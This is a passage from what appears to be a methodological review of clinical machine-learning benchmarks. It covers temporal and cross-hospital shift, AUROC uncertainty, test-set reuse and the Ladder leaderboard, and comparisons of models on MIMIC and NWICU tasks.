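| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Recurrent network, vital signs and age | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Logistic regression, Epic-style | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |

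In October 2015, the hospital switched to a new edition of the diagnosis codes, which a network trained on the old codes could not use. On a random split, the network scores 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without them, so they seem harmless. On data from 2017–2019, it scores 0.146 higher without them. A researcher who chose inputs using the random split would have kept the codes, which made the model much worse in later years.

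The sepsis label also shifted later. Sepsis-3 dates an infection partly by its cultures, and doctors took fewer cultures early in the stay, so the average onset went from 9 hours after admission to 12. These figures exaggerate the risk for a hospital that maintains its model, because nobody retrained the models after 2010. The random split also had training data from every period, which accounts for part of its higher scores. The models copy only the inputs of the commercial products.

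Large overall changes over time may be uncommon. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, tested 1,010 prediction tasks on claims from 2015 to 2020. They detected a shift across the whole population in 9.7% of the tasks, but a shift in at least some group of patients in 93.0%. The average result of a temporal test can therefore stay stable while the model gets worse for some patients. These percentages come from insurance claims and may not hold for hospital records.

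### Testing on other hospitals

In a leave-one-hospital-out test, researchers train a model on all hospitals but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each hospital. eICU is well suited to this test because it covers 208 hospitals, but Sheikhalishahi and colleagues do not appear to hold out whole hospitals in their eICU benchmark.

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, report that cross-validation over many eICU hospitals gives a reasonable estimate of performance in new hospitals. They also found that a single model trained across hospitals transferred well to new ones, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data.

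Studies that move a model from one hospital to another find larger losses. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, models that predict death in intensive care lost between 0.065 (logistic regression) and 0.115 (multilayer perceptron) of AUROC when they moved from one hospital's data to MIMIC-IV. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* compares a model from MIMIC with models that use local data. Its AUROCs for predicting death are:

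| Test data | MIMIC model, unchanged | New model trained on local data | MIMIC model, then trained further on local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.942 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| eICU | 0.834 | 0.950 | 0.955 |
| HiRID (Bern) | 0.868 | 0.971 | 0.986 |
| Amsterdam | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.974 |

The unchanged model did no better than chance in Amsterdam, where a locally trained one scored 0.963. Deaths there were predictable from the records, so the most likely explanation is that the two hospitals record or code some inputs differently. A test on held-out MIMIC patients could not have detected this difference.

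These results are compatible with those from eICU. All eICU hospitals send their data to one Philips system, so a variable usually has the same meaning in each of them, and a model trained on many of these hospitals has seen a range of patients and clinical practices. A model trained in Boston and moved to Amsterdam has neither advantage. Cross-validation within eICU therefore gives a fair estimate of how a model will perform at another hospital on the same system, but a poor estimate for a hospital with different software.

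The hospitals in the test set also need to vary between repeated splits. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps the 82 eICU hospitals with at least 500 records and assigns whole hospitals to training, model selection, calibration or testing, with about 20% for testing. It repeats the assignment ten times so that the result doesn't depend on which 16 or so hospitals are chosen for testing.

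In *Inter hospital external validation of interpretable machine learning based triage score*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a points score for emergency care at each of three Korean hospitals and tested each score at all three. They used AutoScore, which also produced a points score in the Boston benchmark. The hospitals converted their records to a shared format and ran the same code, so no patient data had to leave any hospital. The scores use eight items, including age, blood pressure and consciousness, to predict death within two days of the visit. The table gives AUROCs.

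| Score built at | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| Hospital B | 0.893 | 0.919 | 0.930 |
| Hospital C | 0.885 | 0.929 | 0.930 |
| All three, combined | 0.904 | 0.929 | 0.933 |

(The published headings are ambiguous about which side is the test hospital, but the combined row makes sense only in this arrangement. The abstract gives 0.899 as the lowest result between hospitals, while the table has 0.885.)

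The scores worked well at other hospitals, though the gap was largest at hospital A, where the scores from B and C performed 0.020 and 0.028 worse than A's own. Of the patients who died at A, 74% had cancer, compared with 9.5% at B and 5% at C. Even the gap at A could be due to chance, because each test set held 30% of a hospital's visits, or roughly 110 to 140 deaths, and the confidence intervals extend about 0.03 to 0.04 on either side.

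Models that predict death within two days are also relatively easy to transfer between hospitals. An unconscious patient with very low blood pressure is in danger anywhere, whereas hospital admission depends on local bed availability and practice. The Korean results are therefore weak evidence that the Boston admission models would transfer.

### One fixed split or many?

A fixed test set keeps results comparable across papers even if it happens to contain many difficult cases. Those cases lower every model's score, so the difference between two models varies less from one test set to another than either score does. A fixed split also suits pretrained models, because each new split would require repeating the pretraining to keep the new test patients out of the pretraining data.

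A different draw of patients might have given a different result, and a single split can't show how different. In *Representation Before Training*, two separate patient-level draws from MIMIC-IV produced test sets with 1,153 and 1,224 cases of mechanical ventilation. The second had 6% more cases even though its cohort was limited to patients with an intensive care record.

How much a random split affects the results depends on the size of the dataset. When Nestor and colleagues repeated a random split of their 21,877 stays, the random forest's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.02. The emergency test set has 5,126 critical outcomes, and gradient boosting's confidence interval there extends only 0.004 on either side of the estimate. Such an interval reflects the choice of test patients but not the effect of training on a different sample.

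Cross-validation and repeated random splits measure more of this variation, but their results are easy to over-read. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their patients, so the five scores are not five independent experiments. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites work by Nadeau and Bengio on why the ordinary formula then understates the uncertainty. Their correction applies to the differences between two models over $k$ test rounds. If $s^2$ is the variance of these differences, and $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ are the sizes of the two sets, the variance of the average difference becomes

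$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

in place of $s^2/k$. With ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation, $k$ is 50 and the second term is 1/4, so the corrected standard error is about 3.7 times the ordinary one. More repeats shrink only the first term. The Parkinson's study used this correction on its fold-by-fold averages, and the 95% interval for the gap between its two splits widened to run from −0.021 to 0.371, which includes zero.

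For the emergency data, a reasonable compromise would be to publish one fixed test set for comparing papers and a list of ten other splits on which researchers report the difference between their model and a baseline. In every split, no patient would appear in both the training and test sets. The ten extra splits would show whether a model's advantage holds when patients are divided differently. They could not replace the fixed test set because, like cross-validation, they leave no patients for a final check.

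## Does repeated use of one test set make a leaderboard unreliable?

A fixed test set lets researchers compare papers written years apart, but it also means they score every new model on the same patients. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) still uses the MIMIC-III test patients that Harutyunyan and colleagues set aside in 2017.

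Chance and adaptive overfitting can both make a leaderboard's ranking wrong. Chance affects a score even if a researcher uses the test set only once, because a few thousand patients never represent all patients exactly. Adaptive overfitting is the gain in score that comes from choosing models by their results on the same test set, and it can grow each time someone looks at a score.

### How much of an AUROC is chance?

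The standard error of a score is roughly how far it typically lies from the score the same model would get on an unlimited number of similar patients. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for it. Write $A$ for the AUROC, $n_1$ for the number of patients with the outcome and $n_0$ for the number without it:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

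$Q_1$ is the probability that two random patients with the outcome both rank above one random patient without it. $Q_2$ is the probability that one random patient with the outcome ranks above two random patients without it. Hanley and McNeil found that the exact distribution of the scores matters little, so $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ approximate them well enough for planning a study.

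The test set for the 48-hour mortality task on MIMIC-III has 3,236 stays. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that 13.23% of the training and test patients together died, which would mean about 430 deaths in the test set. The 2025 paper found about 11% in the 2,448 test stays that also had usable notes, which would mean about 360 deaths in the full set. With 356 deaths, 2,880 survivors and an AUROC of 0.85, $Q_1$ is 0.739 and $Q_2$ is 0.781, so

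$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.13 + 5.90 + 168.66}{356 \times 2{,}880}} = 0.013$$

With 428 deaths in the test set, the standard error of the AUROC is 0.012. A model that scores 0.85 could therefore have a true AUROC from about 0.82 to 0.88. The best network of 2017 scored 0.8625 on this task and a transformer scored 0.868 in 2024, a gap of less than half a standard error.

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the last term in the numerator, which shrinks only as the number of deaths grows. Doubling the number of survivors would lower the standard error from 0.0131 to 0.0129. Lowering it to 0.005 would require about 2,400 deaths in the test set, and the whole benchmark, including the training set, has 2,797. Restricting the test set to stays with notes, as the 2025 paper did, leaves about 270 deaths and raises the standard error to 0.015.

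The Boston emergency test set is much larger, with 88,287 visits and 5,126 critical outcomes. For gradient boosting's AUROC of 0.880, the formula gives a standard error of 0.003 and a 95% interval of ±0.006. The published interval is narrower, at ±0.004. Hanley and McNeil chose their approximation partly because it tends to overestimate the standard error at high AUROCs. If it overestimates by the same proportion on MIMIC-III, the standard error there is closer to 0.009 than to 0.013, and the gains calculated below for that test set would shrink by about a third.

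### Two models on the same patients

Difficult test patients lower every model's score, so two models' errors partly cancel when a researcher subtracts one score from the other. If $r$ is the correlation between the two errors, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

If each model's score has a standard error of 0.013 and the scores are uncorrelated, the standard error of their difference is 0.018, so a lead must reach about 0.036 to pass the usual 95% test. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.006 and a lead of about 0.011 is enough. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), shows how to estimate the correlation from the two sets of ratings.

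Without this correction, small differences are almost impossible to detect. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula for sample size assumes that each model is tested on different patients. Under that assumption, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86 requires about 9,200 patients with the outcome and 9,200 without it for each model.

Researchers can use the paired method only if they have both models' predictions for each patient. If they copy a competing model's AUROC from an earlier paper, they have only the two AUROCs to compare, so they have to use the wider interval or guess the correlation. Publishing each test patient's predicted risk along with the code would let later researchers use the paired method.

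### The best of fifty equal models

Suppose 50 groups each test a model on the MIMIC-III mortality task, and every model has a true AUROC of exactly 0.85. If the measured scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.013, the highest will on average be 2.25 standard deviations, or 0.029, above the true value. The top score on the leaderboard would then be about 0.879, even though no model is better than the others.

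The models are scored on the same test patients, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation is $r$, each error splits into a part common to all the models and a part specific to one model. The specific part has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r}$ times the standard error. The common part shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which model wins, and it averages to zero over many possible test sets. With $r = 0.9$, the winner's expected gain is 2.25 × 0.013 × √0.1, or about 0.009.

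The table gives the winner's expected gain in AUROC when all the models are equally good.

| Models tested | MIMIC-III mortality, independent errors | MIMIC-III mortality, correlation 0.9 | Emergency critical outcome, independent errors | Emergency critical outcome, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

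The false lead grows slowly with the number of models, so testing twenty times as many increases it by less than half. The size of the test set matters more. Even testing 1,000 models on the emergency data produces a smaller false lead than testing ten on MIMIC-III.

A single group that tests 50 versions of its own model and reports the best one gets the same false gain, unless it chooses the version on validation data. Leaderboard readers can't choose the winner on validation data, because they see it only after the entries have been ranked on the test set.

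### Using scores to design the next model

The 50 models above were finished before anyone saw a score. The gain can be much larger if researchers use each score to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on the leaderboard of a competition to guess secret yes-or-no labels. The attack requires no knowledge of the data.

1. Submit many sets of random guesses.
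2. Note which sets scored better than 50%. They did so by luck, but each one agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than chance.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the lucky sets gave.

A majority vote among the random submissions that scored above 50% adds up their small amounts of luck. With 4,000 labels and 500 random submissions, the vote should get about 58% of those labels right, but still only 50% on any other cases. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the public leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the final entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

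For $k$ models fixed in advance and a test set of $n$ cases, the largest error in any score grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. Under the attack, it grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore increases the largest error by about 40% if the models are fixed in advance, and tenfold under the attack.

Some common habits among clinical researchers work in a similar way to submitting random guesses. A group might keep an extra input because it raised the test score, or average the five models that did best on the test set. Each choice can fit the next model slightly to chance patterns in that test set.

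### How the Ladder limits the damage

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, changes what the leaderboard shows. It scores models by a loss, such as the share of wrong predictions, so lower scores are better. The organisers first choose a step size, for example 0.01.

1. The leaderboard scores the first submission and publishes its loss, rounded to the nearest step. A loss of 0.200 appears as 0.20.
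2. For each later submission, it compares the new loss with the best published one.
3. If the new loss is lower by more than one step, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded again.
4. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the competitor finds out only that the submission was not clearly better.

After 0.20, a submission with a loss of 0.194 gets the answer 0.20, and one with 0.188 gets 0.19.

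The loss lies between 0 and 1, so with a step of 0.01 the published record can improve only about 100 times, however many models are submitted. Competitors' later choices can depend on the test set only through these announcements, which limits how many different sequences of models could arise. A standard bound on chance errors can then cover all of these sequences at once.

Blum and Hardt measure the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the published record and the true loss of the best model so far. With a suitable step size, this gap is very likely to be at most of the order

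$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions on a test set of 3,236 cases raises the bound on the Ladder's leaderboard error by about 11%. "The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" also proves that, with $k$ submissions and $n$ test cases, no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. The Ladder is therefore close to this limit in how its error depends on $k$, but it needs more data than the limit requires.

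The bound is more useful for showing how the error grows than for judging a particular clinical score. For 100 submissions on 3,236 cases, the full version of the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.22, even with the best step size. That is far larger than the gaps on clinical leaderboards. The bound also applies only to losses averaged over individual cases, which excludes AUROC because it compares pairs of patients.

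A second version of the Ladder needs no step size. It announces a new record only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference from the old record. When Blum and Hardt used it to replay 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating competition on the contest website Kaggle, the rankings hardly changed. They also compared the public top ten on separate data. After they corrected for nine comparisons, only two of the other nine submissions differed reliably from the leader.

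### Did popular benchmarks wear out?

In practice, reusing a test set has caused much less harm than the worst case described by theory. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle shows competitors their scores on one part of the test set and keeps their scores on the rest secret until the end. If competitors had overfitted to the public part, their scores should drop on the private part.

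Repeated use of one test set mostly didn't make Kaggle leaderboards unreliable. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores nearly always matched closely, even with up to 35,000 submissions. Two of the four most popular competitions showed a gap of about one percentage point among the top tenth of submissions, and in one of those two the private scores were higher. Results were similar in the 40 competitions scored by AUROC, though Roelofs and colleagues couldn't calculate from Kaggle's data how much of the variation was due to chance.

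Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had large gaps. One had public and private parts that were not comparable, and the other four had small test sets, one of which contained about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Hospital data have a milder form of the same problem when one patient supplies many stays or visits. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum. That figure comes from competitions scored by accuracy, and for AUROC the number of patients with the outcome matters more. A test set of 10,000 stays with a death rate of 2% has only 200 deaths, and an AUROC of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.017.

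The other evidence comes from image classification. A group led by Benjamin Recht built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled images, by following the original procedures. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) summarize the results in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Accuracy fell on the new images, so the original scores were too high, but the ranking of models largely held, even though there had been more time to adapt newer models to the old images.

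Blum and Hardt suggest that reusing a test set may do less harm because researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder's rule. Mania and colleagues offer another reason, that the models resemble one another. Across pairs of 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, compared with 62% if they had made their mistakes independently. Similar models provide fewer independent chances for a lucky score. By their calculation, the observed similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models before one of the scores is likely to be off by more than a percentage point.

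The calculation for 50 models used a correlation of 0.9 between models' mistakes. For the image classifiers, which had an average error rate of 24.4% and agreed on 85% of images, the correlation is only about 0.6. At 0.6, the best of 50 equal models on the MIMIC-III task would appear 0.018 better, twice the gain at 0.9. Clinical models trained on the same 17 variables may be more alike than image classifiers, but nobody seems to have measured this.

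### When a benchmark reports several scores

Kaggle ranks competitors by one score, while many clinical benchmarks report several. The MIMIC-III benchmark has four tasks, one of which produces 25 AUROCs, and FoMoH has 14 tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that reporting several scores can weaken the Ladder's protection against overfitting to the test set.

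One of their examples has three models and two tasks, with losses between 0 and 1.

| Model, in order of arrival | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Best for someone who cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | task 1 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | both tasks equally |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | task 2 |

When a leaderboard ranks models by one score, a new model reveals something new about the test set only if it beats the record. If there are two scores, each new model in a series can be the best for some users when it is added, so each one reveals something new. The number of times a model can become the best for some users can grow exponentially with the number of tasks.

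Allouah and Duchi prove how large a test set must be to give reliable answers for every weighting of the tasks after $k$ submissions. For any fixed number of tasks, the required size grows with $\log k$, as it does for one score. Once the number of tasks reaches the order of $\log k$, the required size grows with $\sqrt{k}$, even if the leaderboard publishes only the winner's name.

They then attacked four benchmarks for language models using "routers", programs that send each question to one of two existing models. They submitted thousands of random routers and built a final one by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. One leaderboard showed a router's average score only if it set a new record. The other showed its score on every task, unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

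| Leaderboard reveals | Gap between published and fresh-data scores | Final router first on the reused data but not on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| new records on the average score | 4.1 points | 48.5% of trials |
| scores on every task | 8.4 points | 95.2% of trials |

The gaps are 90th percentiles, and both columns average over the four benchmarks. The final router never came first on fresh data. The attack was deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions, so it shows what can happen, not what usually happens. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary model development.

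This conflicts with the advice, supported by the random tasks of Pollet and McDermott, to rank clinical models on a varied set of tasks. A benchmark can keep most of the benefit by ranking models on one average chosen in advance. Researchers would still see the separate scores and could react to them, but they could not pick a flattering combination afterwards.

### The sepsis challenge with a hidden hospital

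The best clinical test of these ideas is a competition that PhysioNet and the Computing in Cardiology conference ran in 2019, described in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020). Entrants had to predict sepsis every hour from 40 clinical variables, ideally six hours before onset. The organisers released records of 40,336 patients from two hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (A) and Emory in Atlanta (B). They kept back records of 24,819 patients from A, B and an unnamed third system (C).

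Teams submitted code, and the organisers ran it on the hidden patients. Each team could have five entries scored in a trial phase and ten in the official phase. During the official phase, teams saw scores only for hospital A's hidden patients. The organisers used the full hidden set once, at the end, to score each team's nominated entry.

The official phase drew 853 entries from 104 teams, of which 430 entries from 88 teams ran well enough to be scored. Some supposedly separate teams got exactly the same score. The organisers matched email addresses, team names and code accounts, found several forbidden collaborations and disqualified the entrants. Even in an academic contest, some entrants broke the rules to get a few extra looks at the test set.

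Models generally did much better at hospitals A and B than at C, the new hospital. The organisers ranked entries by a utility score that rewards early warnings and penalises false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that never predicts sepsis scores 0. According to *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis*, one team's score dropped from 0.522 on the public data to 0.364 on hidden data. The choice of metric also mattered more at C, where the rank correlation between AUROC and utility was only 0.05, compared with 0.79 at A and 0.84 at B.

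The drop at C could also reflect its different patients and data recording habits, so it doesn't measure adaptive overfitting. Reyna and colleagues note that models that encoded one hospital's data collection habits were especially likely to do badly there. Comparing A and B would be more informative, since teams received repeated scores on A's hidden patients and none on B's. Reyna and colleagues report good results at both. This is weak support for the Kaggle finding that modest reuse does little harm, because the two hospitals differ and no team was allowed more than 15 scored entries.

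### How far does this carry over to MIMIC?

The reassuring evidence comes from settings that protect the test set better than MIMIC does. Kaggle withholds the test labels and limits how often competitors can submit. MIMIC users have the labels, so they can score a model thousands of times and look up which deaths it missed. This gives them far more information than any leaderboard releases, and the Ladder's guarantee does not cover it. Harutyunyan and colleagues ask researchers to use the test set as rarely as possible but cannot check whether they do. Researchers report final scores but seldom say how many times they evaluated on the test set.

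Clinical benchmarks also have smaller test sets and rarer outcomes. The MIMIC-III mortality test set has about a third of the 10,000 cases that Roelofs and colleagues recommend, and only about one in eight of its patients died.

There are also reasons to expect only modest damage from reuse. Careful groups tune their models on validation data, so the test set influences them mainly through others' published results. Scores on the mortality task have also barely risen since 2017, and heavy overfitting would have pushed them up even if the models had not improved. The largest distortions in clinical scores have other causes. In experiments by van de Water and colleagues, changing the definition of sepsis moved an AUROC by 0.10, several times the gain from picking the best of 50 models. Roelofs and colleagues similarly concluded that differences between the two parts of Kaggle's test data caused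 more trouble than reuse did.

No study seems to have directly measured adaptive overfitting on a MIMIC benchmark. Doing so would require scoring every published model on new patients from the same hospital, chosen by the same rules, as with the rebuilt ImageNet. The patients whom MIMIC's custodians withdrew in 2022 and 2023 may be unsuitable because earlier public releases contained them, so existing models may have trained on them. For the MIMIC-III tasks, researchers could use patients from MIMIC-IV who were first admitted after 2012. Medical practice and record-keeping have changed since then, so a general drop in scores would not be informative, but a change in the models' ranking would be.

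Until someone does this, chance and selection are enough to make the top of the mortality ranking unreliable. A lead of less than about 0.01 on that test set is weak evidence that one model is better than another, and a lead of 0.03 is hard to explain by chance unless the models' errors are nearly independent. On the emergency test set, these thresholds are about a quarter as large.

Researchers could adopt the Ladder's second rule without any new infrastructure. They would claim a new best result only if its lead over the previous best exceeded the standard error of the paired difference, which is about 0.006 on the MIMIC-III mortality task if the errors correlate at 0.9. They would also report how many times they had scored a model on the test patients. Journals could ask for both figures now, but a reliable count requires someone else to hold the labels and run the code, as the PhysioNet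 organisers did.

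## Which methods win, and how far does the answer depend on the benchmark?

Researchers share tasks and test sets mainly to learn which methods predict best. The four MIMIC-III tasks from 2017 were the first on hospital records with enough comparable results to judge this, and Bellamy and colleagues gathered those results in 2020.

### Three flat years on MIMIC-III

About 190 papers had cited the benchmark by then, but only 19 had used it unchanged. Some of the others cited it as background, and many altered the preprocessing, the split, the task or the exclusion rules. The 19 papers and the original paper report 210 models scored on the same test patients.

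Bellamy and colleagues plotted the best score from each paper against time and fitted a straight line for each task. None of the lines rose significantly. This is good evidence that no method brought a large improvement, but weaker evidence that there was no progress at all, because a line through a few points can miss a modest rise, and only three of the 19 papers attempted the length-of-stay task.

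They also compared the four most common kinds of model. Each figure below averages the scores that different papers reported for the same method.

| Task and metric | Logistic regression | LSTM | GRU | Attention network (SAnD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, AUROC | 0.834 | 0.850 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| Decompensation, AUROC | 0.870 | 0.898 | 0.897 | 0.895 |
| Phenotyping, average AUROC | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
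| Length of stay, kappa | 0.385 | 0.439 | 0.386 | 0.415 |

The networks beat logistic regression by about 0.03 on phenotyping and decompensation, and only those leads were statistically significant, not the ones on mortality and length of stay. The average for logistic regression on mortality has a standard error of 0.013, nearly as large as the LSTM's lead of 0.016. Since the test patients were the same, the variation in logistic regression's results probably reflects how each group built its inputs and fitted its model.

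Bellamy and colleagues offer several explanations for the flat trend. Mortality may be a poor target, because it depends partly on the decisions of doctors, patients and families. Two people with the same illness may have different chances of dying in intensive care if one has a family and the other is homeless and alone. The best achievable score is also unknown. In medical imaging, it can be estimated from how well trained doctors do the same task, but there is no comparable reference for predicting death. Some of the 19 papers also aimed to make models easier to interpret rather than to raise the score.

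The inputs may matter as much as the method. Of the 210 models, 172 used only the benchmark's 17 default variables per stay. If logistic regression already captures most of the information in those variables about survival, a better network can improve predictions only slightly.

### Twelve models in one framework

In September 2026, Pollet and McDermott ran the broadest controlled comparison so far, covering the 12 models, two databases and 40 tasks introduced earlier. The expert tasks include predicting kidney injury within 48 hours and readmission within 30 days. One of the random tasks is to predict whether a patient will get a certain size of intravenous catheter within a year.

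The table gives the average AUROC over the ten tasks in each setting. XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, and a transformer is a neural network that weighs all the entries in a record against one another.

| Model (first release) | What it is | MIMIC-IV, random | MIMIC-IV, expert | NWICU, random | NWICU, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS-Tab-large (2024) | XGBoost on millions of columns | 0.951 | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.818 |
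| MEDS-EIC-AR (2025) | pretrained network, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.797 |
| MOTOR (2023) | pretrained network, fine-tuned | 0.951 | 0.832 | 0.798 | 0.723 |
| MEDS-EIC-AR (2025) | the same network, not pretrained | 0.930 | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.741 |
| MOTOR (2023) | pretrained network, linear probe | 0.942 | 0.808 | 0.782 | 0.717 |
| ICU-XGBoost (2017) | XGBoost on a few curated columns | 0.904 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.759 |
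| RETAIN (2016) | recurrent network | 0.925 | 0.759 | 0.806 | 0.715 |
| DuETT (2023) | transformer | 0.910 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.734 |
| MEDS-Tab-tiny (2024) | smaller version of MEDS-Tab-large | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.719 |
| TECO (2025) | transformer | 0.875 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.661 |
| MEDS-Tab-LR (2024) | logistic regression on MEDS-Tab columns | 0.830 | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.595 |
| BEHRT (2019) | transformer, reads mainly diagnoses | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.574 | 0.563 |

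Newer models did not reliably beat older ones. RETAIN (2016) outscored TECO (2025) in all four settings, and the winner uses a learning method from 2014.

Much of the 76% to 92% agreement between settings comes from pairs of models that are easy to order. MEDS-Tab-large came first everywhere, and TECO, MEDS-Tab-LR and BEHRT always filled the last three places, which fixes the order of 35 of the 66 pairs. Agreement between settings on the other eight models, recounted from the published averages, ranged from 46% to 86%.

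The lowest figure compares the random and expert tasks on NWICU, where the two rankings of the middle eight methods agreed no more than expected by chance. RETAIN ranked third on the random tasks and ninth on the expert ones, while ICU-XGBoost ranked eighth on the random tasks and third on the expert ones. Random tasks can therefore identify very good and very bad methods with little effort, but they are much less useful for choosing between methods of similar quality, which is what most papers introducing a new model try to do.

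Results on individual random tasks went against the average order of methods in 8.3% of comparisons on MIMIC-IV and 10.9% on NWICU, between a half and two thirds of the rates for expert tasks. Pollet and McDermott take the difference as a sign that clinical tasks suit some methods better than others. Some of the difference is probably due to chance, because they accepted expert tasks with as few as 40 test cases in the smaller outcome group but required 150 for random ones. One expert task, circulatory failure on MIMIC-IV, had 45. By their rule of thumb, the standard error of an AUROC can reach about 0.075 with 45 cases and 0.041 with 150.

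They also split the variation in AUROC into parts due to the model, the task and the combination of the two. The combination accounted for about 24% of the variation on expert tasks and under 10% on random ones. However, these shares include chance error, because each model had only one score per task.

A comparison across databases gives better evidence of a real effect, because chance errors in the Boston data would not repeat in the Chicago data. Six clinical questions, such as readmission within 30 days, exist for both databases. The rankings of the 12 models on the two databases had an average correlation of 0.60 when the question was the same and 0.44 when two different questions from the six were paired (p = 0.019). The effect looks smaller when the comparison is with all mismatched pairs of tasks, including random ones, which had an average correlation of 0.55.

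### Why the boosted trees came first

MEDS-Tab-large counts and summarizes every code in the database over several past time windows. This gives 5,983,579 columns on MIMIC-IV and 1,103,767 on NWICU, most of them empty for any one patient. ICU-XGBoost, modelled on the 2017 study of mortality papers, uses the same learning program on a few hand-picked measurements. Over all 40 tasks, ICU-XGBoost averaged 0.804 and MEDS-Tab-large averaged 0.869.

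The extra columns did not help every method. MEDS-Tab-LR used the same kind of wide table and averaged only 0.706. A tree splits on one column at a time and can leave millions of others unused, which may be why boosting did well on the wide table and logistic regression did not.

On the emergency benchmark, with 64 inputs prepared in advance, boosted trees and logistic regression scored within 0.02 of each other. Pollet and McDermott's results suggest that the gap can be far wider when the model has to select the useful inputs itself.

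Curated inputs were enough for some tasks. On NWICU, ICU-XGBoost had the best score of all 12 models for kidney injury (0.859) and low platelet count (0.902), which can largely be predicted from recent laboratory results. But on readmission it ranked eleventh on MIMIC-IV and tenth on NWICU. A benchmark made only of laboratory outcomes in intensive care would have supported the view that a few well-chosen variables are enough.

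The winner, MEDS-Tab-large, was also slow. On the 15 random tasks with verified timings, it took about 16 hours per task and averaged 0.908. MEDS-EIC-AR took a little over one hour, including its share of the pretraining, and averaged 0.893. ICU-XGBoost took seven seconds and averaged 0.847. Hardware varied between models, so only the large differences in time mean much, but a benchmark that counted computing time could reasonably rank any of the three first.

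### Prediction horizon and pretraining

In pretraining, MEDS-EIC-AR learns to predict the next entry in a record, which usually follows within a short time. MOTOR learns to estimate when codes will occur, and these may be far off. Pollet and McDermott therefore expected MOTOR's performance to improve relative to MEDS-EIC-AR's as the prediction horizon grew, and tested this on the random tasks.

On NWICU, the rank correlation between the prediction horizon and MOTOR's advantage over MEDS-EIC-AR was 0.795 (p = 0.016). MEDS-EIC-AR scored 0.843 and MOTOR 0.774 on predicting a heparin injection within three days, but MOTOR led 0.771 to 0.724 on predicting a chest X-ray within two years. The correlation on MIMIC-IV was also positive but weaker (0.483, p = 0.16). With only ten tasks per database, this pattern is promising but not established.

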